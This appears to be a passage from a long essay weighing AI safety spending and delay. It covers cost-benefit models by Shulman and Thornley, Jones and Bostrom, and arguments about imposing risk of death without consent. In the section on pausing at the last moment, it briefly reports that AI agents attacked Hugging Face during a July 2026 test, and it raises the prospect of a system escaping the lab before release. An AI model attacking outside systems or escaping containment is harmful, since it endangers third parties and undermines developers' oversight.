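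The AI spending may be justified even if it reduces risk only slightly. Even on the hard inputs, $10 billion is worth spending to cut the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century comes to about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove roughly 1/700 of the AI risk. It would be odd to feel sure that $10 billion of research and regulation couldn't do that. But Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk comes from the AI spending, and safety work can backfire if it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

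They also treat Ord's entire 10% estimate as a risk of mass death, although it includes permanent disempowerment, so their calculation may overstate the number of deaths.

### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley test one programme, while the economist Charles Jones looks for the best amount to spend on reducing existential risk from AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that would be around 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

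The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the danger completely, and perhaps no amount of money can do that. So Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the best division,

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of it for an average American. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is

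0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much people are already spending, because each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The baseline assumptions are:

- With no spending on safety, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk.
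- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts this more simply: a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- Future generations have no weight at all.

On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Adding just one future generation the size of the present one raises the best amount to 29.5%.

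Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2%.

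The model's optimal spending is zero when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. Cutting either the risk or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to produce that result. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.4% risk by 2100 evenly over the century gives a ten-year risk of roughly 0.05%, which also puts optimal spending at zero. The 65.1% is the share of runs that justify spending 1% of GDP when the inputs are drawn from ranges Jones chose, not the probability that such spending is justified. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the share rose to 86.5%.

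Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, spending on catastrophic risk from AI was below $100 million a year.

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value he puts on a life, though. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person, and in the baseline, spending that much cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth only $25,000 a person, yet the model's optimal spending is more than one and a half times a year's GDP. The explanation seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. If that is right, the shares of GDP are much too high, and the baseline assumptions would justify no spending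 at all.

The broader conclusion could still be true, because safety work may be far more effective than the baseline assumption. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $9,000. Jones values the remaining life of a typical person ten years from now at $7.5 million, so the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage points, or about an eighth of a 1% risk. In the slides he calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify, and that would require a reduction of only about 0.04 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore about how much the spending would reduce the risk, and neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley have much evidence on that.

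It isn't even clear what the money would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, while the nature of an investment in AI safety is much vaguer. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI, so part of the price might be slower progress, which never appears in a safety budget. (Jones has a separate model of how much risk to accept for the sake of growth.)

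### What people actually pay to avoid extinction

Both calculations treat the death of everyone as the sum of many single deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies act on this view, and uses asteroids as a test. Since 2015 the United States has funded a serious effort to find dangerous asteroids and learn to deflect them. Chevalier generously puts the cost at $3 billion and guesses that the effort halved the risk. Over ten years, this lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves around 4,000 lives on average. The country paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

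That matters because cost-benefit analysis is justified by what people are willing to pay. At $0.75 million a life, the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's programme drops from $646 billion to about $69 billion on the hard inputs, far below its cost. On their preferred inputs, the benefit is still about $510 billion, narrowly above the cost.

Chevalier considers whether people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of its deaths. The asteroid figure is weak evidence that they do, because a budget passed by Congress doesn't directly measure what citizens want. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Voters are also bad at judging whether spending is adequate when the probability is tiny, and for AI there is no agreed probability to look up.

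Other countries also have a reason to let the United States pay for an asteroid defence, because it protects everyone. Chevalier expects this free-rider problem to be worse with AI, because if Americans accept costly limits on development, another country might gain by racing ahead, which would undo some of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley focus on what countries could gain by cooperating. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their hard inputs, but a group of countries should be willing to share the bill.

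### Worth funding, or the best use of money?

A programme that passes a government's test, and is an excellent buy for the US Treasury, can still be a poor one for a donor who is free to give anywhere. If Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves American lives for about $2.2 million each. It would also save people in other countries. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points saves an expected 5 million lives, so the cost per life worldwide is about $80,000. With a 0.5-point cut it is $16,000. In 2022 GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, put the cost of saving a life at about $4,500 for work such as handing out bed nets against malaria.

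To match bed nets, which save a life for $4,500, the $10 billion of AI spending would have to save 2.2 million lives on average. That would require cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.044 percentage points, nearly thirty times the cut needed to pass the American government's test.

In 2022, after Nanda and Alexander suggested that people could work on existential risk without caring about future generations, effective altruists debated how much spending the lives of people alive now would justify. By one estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than the best global health charities. In a world of 7.8 billion people, that reduction would save 78 million lives in expectation, so $234 billion comes to $3,000 a life. The US government could justify spending $16.5 trillion on the same reduction, counting only American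 lives at $5 million each.

One rough estimate for AI is based on the assumption that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk. That is $3 billion for 8 million lives, or $375 each, which is twelve times as cost-effective as bed nets. But the assumed effect was little more than a guess, and the first billion dollars probably does the most good. If later money is ten times less effective, the cost rises to $3,750 per life and the advantage mostly disappears, and if it is a hundred times less effective, bed nets are far more cost-effective. The estimate also overstates the benefit to people alive today because it multiplies a century's risk by today's population, although a catastrophe late in the century would kill far fewer of them.

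Gregory Lewis had reached a similar view in 2018, when he estimated that reducing existential risk costs around $10,000 for each year of life saved among people who already exist. Saving a child with bed nets costs about $90 per year of life at GiveWell's price, if the child lives another fifty years, so Lewis thought reducing existential risk was unlikely to be the best buy for someone who cares only about existing people. He still thought it a good buy, and $10,000 is far below the $50,000 threshold for medical treatment in the United States. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because so much about AI has changed, but his distinction between a good buy and the best buy still holds.

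So the objection to Nanda and Alexander is partly right. Someone who counts only people alive now has good reason to want governments to spend much more on AI safety, but no clear reason to rank it above global health. That ranking is much easier to defend for someone who values the future ten or a hundred times as much as the present. Most public money, however, would not otherwise go to bed nets. A US agency that turned down Shulman and Thornley's programme would be more likely to spend the money on road safety or cleaner air, where saving a life often costs more.

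### Does longtermism demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley's point that voters won't make extreme sacrifices for the far future is part of a broader objection. They think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", meaning that it supports the spending they want and much more. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this.

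Ord denied that longtermists have to go that far. He argued that a moral theory can limit the sacrifices it requires, and that his own proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* he observed that the world spends less than a thousandth of a per cent of its income on existential risks. He suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, so that humanity would spend more on securing its future than on ice cream, with 1% as a possible later target. He thought this was not very different from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which he put at 2% of a year's US GDP. They pointed out that the $400 billion was for a decade, so their programme costs only about 0.2% a year.

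Ord also argued that being the generation that ends humanity is especially bad on many moral views, and that there is no reason to expect all of them to overshoot. Shulman and Thornley granted this, but replied that their charge of overshooting was aimed at the argument from the size of the future population. They objected that Ord's other arguments set no threshold for spending. An official deciding whether to fund a measure needs to know how much it must reduce the risk per billion dollars, and that figure can't be worked out from a duty to one's ancestors.

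Ord seems right that a longtermist can consistently stop at 1%, and Shulman and Thornley seem right that the reason for stopping has to come from outside longtermism. But cost-benefit analysis doesn't guarantee moderation either. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk would be worth $1 million to each American at the value Jones puts on a life, which is more than ten years' income. Economists derive that value from tiny risks, and people plainly can't pay at the same rate to remove huge ones. Even a more careful calculation might call for drastic sacrifices. The difference from longtermism is that the people making them would be protecting their own lives.

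Shulman and Thornley also allow for moral reasons that set no threshold for spending. They would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, as US agencies have sometimes done. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for the survivors of a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to win that money by persuasion and to accept the limit that voters set. A voter who doesn't care about the size of the future population, but feels she owes it to her ancestors to keep humanity going, could contribute her $5 on the same terms.

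## Whether people alive now would gain from faster AI development

Unless medicine changes radically, everyone alive now will die even without an AI catastrophe, most of them within a few decades. Advanced AI might bring about that change. If so, slowing AI down for safety would also mean that some people die before the new treatments arrive, and these are people the present-generation case is meant to protect. Someone who counts only the living can't dismiss this objection by pointing to future generations.

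The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised readers of his earlier work because in 2003 he had argued that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, since so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. In the new paper, he leaves those lives out and asks when people alive now should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

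### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease might die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him fairly soon. About 170,000 people already die every day, so in Bostrom's view forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone at launch is x, launching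 raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If success gives people only 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation puts the limit at one in three. It rises to two in three if those 60 years are also twice as good as life now.

The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. A million years would raise the limit to 99.996%. Even if success had only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise left people with 40, the limit would be about 77%. Counting only people alive now no longer caps the stakes if each of them might live for thousands of years. A small chance of an enormous benefit can then dominate the calculation, much as it does in the longtermist argument.

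### When waiting pays

Besides launching AI now or never, people could wait while researchers make it safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. Whether waiting a year is worthwhile depends on how much safer AI would become in that year.

Call the present risk p, the share of people who die each year d, and the amount by which a year of safety work lowers the risk f. If the launch happens now, a typical person's chance of reaching the long life is 1 − p. If it happens in a year, the person must first survive the year and then the launch, and the chance of doing both is

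(1 − d) × (1 − p + f).

Waiting is better if this is larger than 1 − p. Multiplying out, and ignoring the tiny product of d and f, gives a simple rule:

f > d × (1 − p).

For people alive now to gain from waiting, the yearly fall in risk has to exceed the yearly death rate times the chance that the launch succeeds. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%. At a 20% risk, the risk therefore has to fall by about 2 percentage points a year (0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02). At a 90% risk, a quarter of a point is enough, because a person who dies while waiting probably wouldn't have survived the launch either.

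Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The yearly gain therefore shrinks as the risk falls, and eventually waiting stops being worthwhile. These figures follow from his formula:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Waiting pays while the risk is above | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Best wait from an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
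| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is very high. It is shorter when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Some of these results are hard to accept. For example, if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and researchers can remove only 1% of that risk each year, launching at once is the best choice under the model.

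The model also seems to overstate how much people would lose from short delays. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but most people have a low chance of dying this year and a much higher one in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the risk in the 20% example needs to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6%, instead of 19%. This correction matters less for delays of several decades, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

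### Changing the assumptions

If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years now, and the ordinary 40 are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is about two and a half years instead of eight months.

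The prospect of a better life after superintelligence, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If that life is twice as good, the person who discounts at 3% should launch at once when the risk is 20%. But this effect is limited, because people must survive the launch to benefit. In the same case, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

Bostrom also accounts for the reluctance most people would have to stake their lives on a coin toss, even if winning doubled their remaining years. Someone who values the thousandth extra year less than the tenth should accept less risk and wait longer. When he uses a level of risk aversion taken from health economics, the best delays get longer, but the general pattern holds.

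Giving priority to the worse off usually favours speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if an AI launch goes wrong, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10% chance of dying this year. If the risk from launching AI now is 20%, waiting a year is in her interest only if it lowers that risk by at least about 8 points. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying, a cut of about 0.06 points is enough. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones, but Bostrom notes that they still have fewer years left.

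On another view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and more years add little. Priority would then go to the young, and the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it attributes to age itself the effects of illness and loneliness in old age. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people want to live, but it is weaker evidence about whether a 900-year-old would, or about people who have religious reasons for not wanting such a life.

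### A pause at the last moment

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work speeds up once engineers have built a system they could deploy, because they can test it and perhaps use it to help with the research. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more per month than a pause now, and the best length is often a few months or a few years. In some scenarios, people alive now should even want companies to reach this stage sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

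He also considers a version in which researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and learn about it from repeated tests. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and the developer launches if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing.

The case for building quickly and then pausing depends on the developer being able to stop. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that pauses alone will soon lose its lead. In his models, all the danger also comes at launch, and a finished system is safe while it stays in the laboratory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before anyone had decided on a release. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, rushing to build it and then pausing would expose people to much of the risk before the pause began.

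Bostrom adopts one moral perspective, leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Much of his caution concerns pauses. A badly designed pause might drive development into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause well, and some are also reasons to prefer a late one.

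### Growth against extinction

AI could make people alive now much richer, as well as lengthen their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction the extra wealth would be worth.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the current value for Americans at 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a typical person consumes around $40,000 a year. This value rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them compared with extra years of life.

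How fast the value of life rises with consumption depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the value of life reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about a third. With stronger risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 in the standard formula), the benefit of extra money shrinks much faster. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2%.

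Even the logarithmic result changes if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%. Growth divided by risk is then only 5, which is below the value of life, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones's first model also has no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, finds that allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year shortens the time people should run the dangerous system, and in some cases means they should never start it.

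Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble and allows AI to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The highest risk worth accepting is then:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% |
| Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Coefficient of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones rounds these limits to 33% for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for more cautious people, and 25% if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" figure is a little low for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

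For cautious people, nearly all of the increase comes from living longer. Jones discounts future years at an effective rate of 1%. With a 1% death rate, the life ahead is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years, and with half that death rate it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50 years, so a person should accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer life alone. This is Bostrom's calculation with more modest numbers. Jones's model also counts people born later, but the limits on acceptable risk would be the same if only the living counted and they discounted their own future at 1%.

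The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%. A cautious person should accept only a much smaller risk for wealth, but should accept a much larger one for a doubled lifespan. So whether a 10% risk is worth taking for people alive now depends mostly on whether AI would extend their lives.

### Who would live longer, and who would die

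Bostrom makes a reasonable case that superintelligence could cure ageing. A system much better than people at science would presumably be good at medicine, and nothing we know of makes ageing incurable in principle. But the objection that people alive now would gain from faster AI development succeeds only if treatments arrive in time for them and reach most of them. When discussing AI just short of superintelligence, Bostrom grants that clinical trials and distribution take years. It's not obvious why they would no longer take years once AI is superintelligent, and each year of delay reduces what today's old and sick people can expect to gain.

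Biologists might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, with the help of much narrower AI. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might want to delay superintelligence by fifty years, because most of them could expect to live to see it. He calculates how a sharp fall in mortality would change the best length of delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. This is a large gap, since his comparison depends on his assumptions about life without superintelligence. The possibility of slowing ageing this way is also a reason for people on both sides to support spending more on the biology of ageing.

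An average can also hide who benefits. Suppose AI were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than people have now, so this would be an improvement by the simple test. Almost everyone would call it mass murder. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so this outcome is equivalent in the model to a 97% chance that everybody dies. A defender could say that killing people to benefit others is different from letting a risky technology go ahead. That seems true, but the distinction relies on a moral idea that life expectancy leaves out. If we admit such ideas, some of them will also count against the gamble.

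Jones recognises a similar problem in his own work. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He adds that many people would disagree and might accept less risk.

Even if superintelligence kills nobody when it is launched, its benefits could be very unequal. Whoever controls it might keep the treatments for themselves or use its power to dominate everyone else. Bostrom sets aside most questions about how countries and individuals would share the gains. He also counts only extinction as failure, so his figures leave out the risk of disempowerment. This omission matters a lot to anyone who would hate to live for centuries under a human or machine ruler whom nobody could remove.

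### What people want besides more years

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they wouldn't name 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. Häggström is 58, so by narrow self-interest he should be keener on an early launch than the average person in Bostrom's model, but he finds the idea abhorrent.

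He reports no survey to support his guess, and people's first reaction to living for 1,000 years may well depend on how they imagine old age. But he is surely right that people want things besides their own survival. They want their children to have children, and many want the world to go on after them. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren would speed it up for their grandparents' sake. That may be true among people already alive, but many people also want humanity to continue, and no opposite wish of similar strength balances that one.

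The wish for humanity to survive belongs to people alive now, so a present-generation view can count it, at least if what is good for people includes getting what they want. In Bostrom's basic model, even a modest wish of this kind can halve the risk they should accept. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. A person who cares only about living longer should want a launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and would then live about 774 years on average. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 16%. In the model, 42% of people now alive would die before that launch, compared with 20% before the earlier one.

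One could reply that people show little such concern in practice, since they have fewer children than their parents did and burn cheap fuel despite decades of warnings about the climate. This behavior is decent evidence that most people don't value the far future as highly as their own, but weaker evidence for the model's assumption that they would give up nothing at all to prevent extinction.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and accuses him of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If readers object to the recklessness, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one perspective implies. The accusation is partly fair, because Bostrom says that surgery is the appropriate comparison without limiting the claim to his chosen perspective, and a policymaker is more likely to remember that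 than the model's limits. But Bostrom does state his perspective, and his title refers to existing people. Philosophers also often need to work out what a view implies before they can judge it. Häggström mentions that the calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic model this happens only if safety work achieves almost nothing, so that waiting wouldn't help. Some people will take this result as a reason to launch, while others will doubt the model.

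### What the case for delay rests on

Some effective altruists think this dispute shows a weakness in the usual argument for slowing AI down, which relies on the number of future lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces that argument to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*.

Critics answer that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the Earth empty, whereas an AI that did so might go on to build its own civilization, possibly with conscious members whose lives went well. A utilitarian who counts all future well-being would then need a reason to think that this civilization would contain less of it than a human one. Without such a reason, the critics say, the case for delay rests on a preference for the human species or on the interests of people alive now, who would often gain from faster AI development.

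Some defenders of delay have replied that we know very little about whether AI systems would have lives of any value, and that these systems would probably not care about what we care about. Others accept that they prefer a human future. That preference isn't obviously a prejudice, because a person can want her own community to survive without thinking that its members are worth more than anyone else.

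The critics seem right that the argument for a very long delay is much weaker without appeal to the far future. But they are too quick to conclude that people alive now would gain from faster development. If success brings wealth but not longer life, a cautious person alive now should refuse even a 5% risk of catastrophe.

### How long people alive now should wait

Spending on safety is easier to justify than delay, because it doesn't make anyone wait for a cure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, and more research raises the share of the remaining risk removed each year from 10% to 50%. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay would then shrink from nine years to four, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3.4%, and average life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,230. Someone impatient for longer life therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research. In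 his slides, Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it. Such a tax would probably also slow AI a little.

Each year of delay needs its own justification. If the risk is 10% and about 0.8% of people die each year, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. A pause to fix a known fault could easily meet that standard, but a pause without any safety work would not. A permanent ban is much harder to defend on this view, unless one thinks that AI won't lengthen lives or that nobody can make it safe enough. Bostrom's formula gives a limited delay even if one shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a hundredth of its current level each year, the best wait is about 35 years.

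Nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to apply the rule with much confidence. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, a change about seven times the yearly reduction in risk that would justify waiting.

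## Exposing people to a risk of death they have not accepted

Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence to heart surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission. If she operates on a man who has refused, she wrongs him, even if the operation was a good bet and he wakes up cured. Someone who takes consent seriously can therefore object to what AI companies are doing without first working out whether people alive now would gain on average. The argument runs:

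1. Each person has a claim that others not put them at serious risk of death without their consent or an adequate justification.
2. The companies developing the most advanced AI put everyone alive at such a risk.
3. They have neither the consent of those people nor an adequate justification.
4. So they wrong those people now, even if no disaster ever follows.

A utilitarian would find the first premise odd. Most people see a large moral difference between risking your own life for some advantage and risking a stranger's life for the same advantage, but utilitarians see none, according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*.

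People can be wronged without being hurt. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly missing a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices. It is debatable whether Beth harmed Adam, but on several plausible accounts she wronged him, which is enough for the argument about AI. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. A man who buries a mine beside a footpath deprives walkers of a safe route even if nobody steps on the mine. Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by moving away, as people who live near a dangerous factory sometimes can.

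The second premise depends on timing. In Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, although he is very worried about the next decade. A company could fairly say that it has hardly endangered anyone yet, but people can object before the danger arrives, just as a crowd can object to a man who is still loading the gun he means to point at them. Part of the conclusion is therefore about the future, namely that developers will seriously wrong people if they carry on without making their systems safe.

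Developers' beliefs about the danger also matter. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. A person who believes that and keeps building it is reckless by his own standards, even if the danger later turns out to be small. LeCun, who thinks the danger is negligible, may be mistaken but isn't reckless in the same way.

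### Why a ban on all risk would forbid driving

A careful driver also puts strangers at risk of death without asking them. If people had a right against every such risk, nobody could drive, fly over a town or light a gas stove in a block of flats. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss this "problem of paralysis" in their 2012 survey of the ethics of imposing risk. This problem is why the first premise is limited to serious risks and allows for an adequate justification, but "serious" and "adequate" then need to be explained.

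In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw that small risks pose an awkward problem for believers in natural rights. They traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they can't easily dismiss such risks as trivial. Suppose they forbid any act with an expected harm of at least a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit, and a driver who passes a pedestrian may well exceed it.

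Philosophers have proposed several ways out, and they give different results for a driver, a nuclear plant and an AI laboratory:

| | Careful driver | Nuclear plant | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold:** forbid only risks above a certain size | Well below any plausible limit | Below it, if the engineers' estimates are right | Far above it, if the risk is 1% |
| **Fair exchange:** accept risks from others in return for imposing similar ones | Works for most adults, who drive or ride too | Works partly, since neighbours get electricity but bear more risk than distant customers | Fails, since hardly anyone else can impose a similar risk |
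| **Compensation:** pay the people harmed or endangered | Insurance pays the injured | Insurance pays for some accidents | Nobody can pay after extinction |
| **Public authorization:** let a legitimate body decide | Traffic laws and driving licences | A regulator that can refuse a licence | No existing body speaks for everyone at risk |

Nozick doubted that anyone could find a principled place for a threshold, but that difficulty matters only for risks close to it. If the threshold is one chance in a million, a 1% risk is 10,000 times too high. Imposing it is like playing Russian roulette on a stranger with a hundred-chamber revolver, which nobody may do just because the gun probably won't fire. Dividing the risk among many projects doesn't do much to justify it. If a hundred training runs each contributed an equal share of the 1%, each would still carry a hundred times the permitted risk.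 A laboratory would do better to argue that the true risk is tiny. At one in ten million, the complaint against it would be about as weak as the complaint against a careful driver.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. Nozick observed that trains and mines can endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers, yet people allow trains because they are useful. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) tries to take account of the rights of both the people at risk and the people whose actions endanger them. Someone who can't drive in a car-dependent town may lose her job and most of her social life, whereas a company that can't train its next model loses profits, and its customers lose whatever the model would have done for them. The customers' loss could be large, so usefulness may count in AI's favour, but the company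 doesn't need to build superintelligence the way an ordinary person needs to get to work.

The idea of a fair exchange comes from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses. Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each of them gains the freedom to do the same. This explains quite well why a driver who takes due care doesn't wrong the pedestrians she passes. Thomas Aquinas had already required such care of people whose lawful acts might kill. Nozick noticed that children are an exception, because they may die before they get anything comparable in return. With AI, nearly everyone is in the children's position. A few thousand engineers and executives impose the risk, and a shopkeeper in Dhaka can't impose anything like it on them. The engineers would die in the catastrophe too, but a drunk driver may also die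 in his own crash, and that doesn't excuse the risk he imposes on others.

### Why compensation fails when everyone may die

Nozick considers three ways a society could treat a risky act. It could forbid the act, allow it if the person responsible compensates those he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he endangers.

He also explains why payment might not be enough even when it is possible. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid, even if you think $2,000 would make up for a broken arm. Other people would worry too, and those he never attacked would get nothing for their fear. So the public has a reason to forbid acts that people dread even when they expect full compensation. Concern about AI is already widespread. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*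 (2026), 55% to 65% of respondents in each of six Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People can give that answer without living in fear, but some of these respondents presumably are afraid, and nobody is compensating them.

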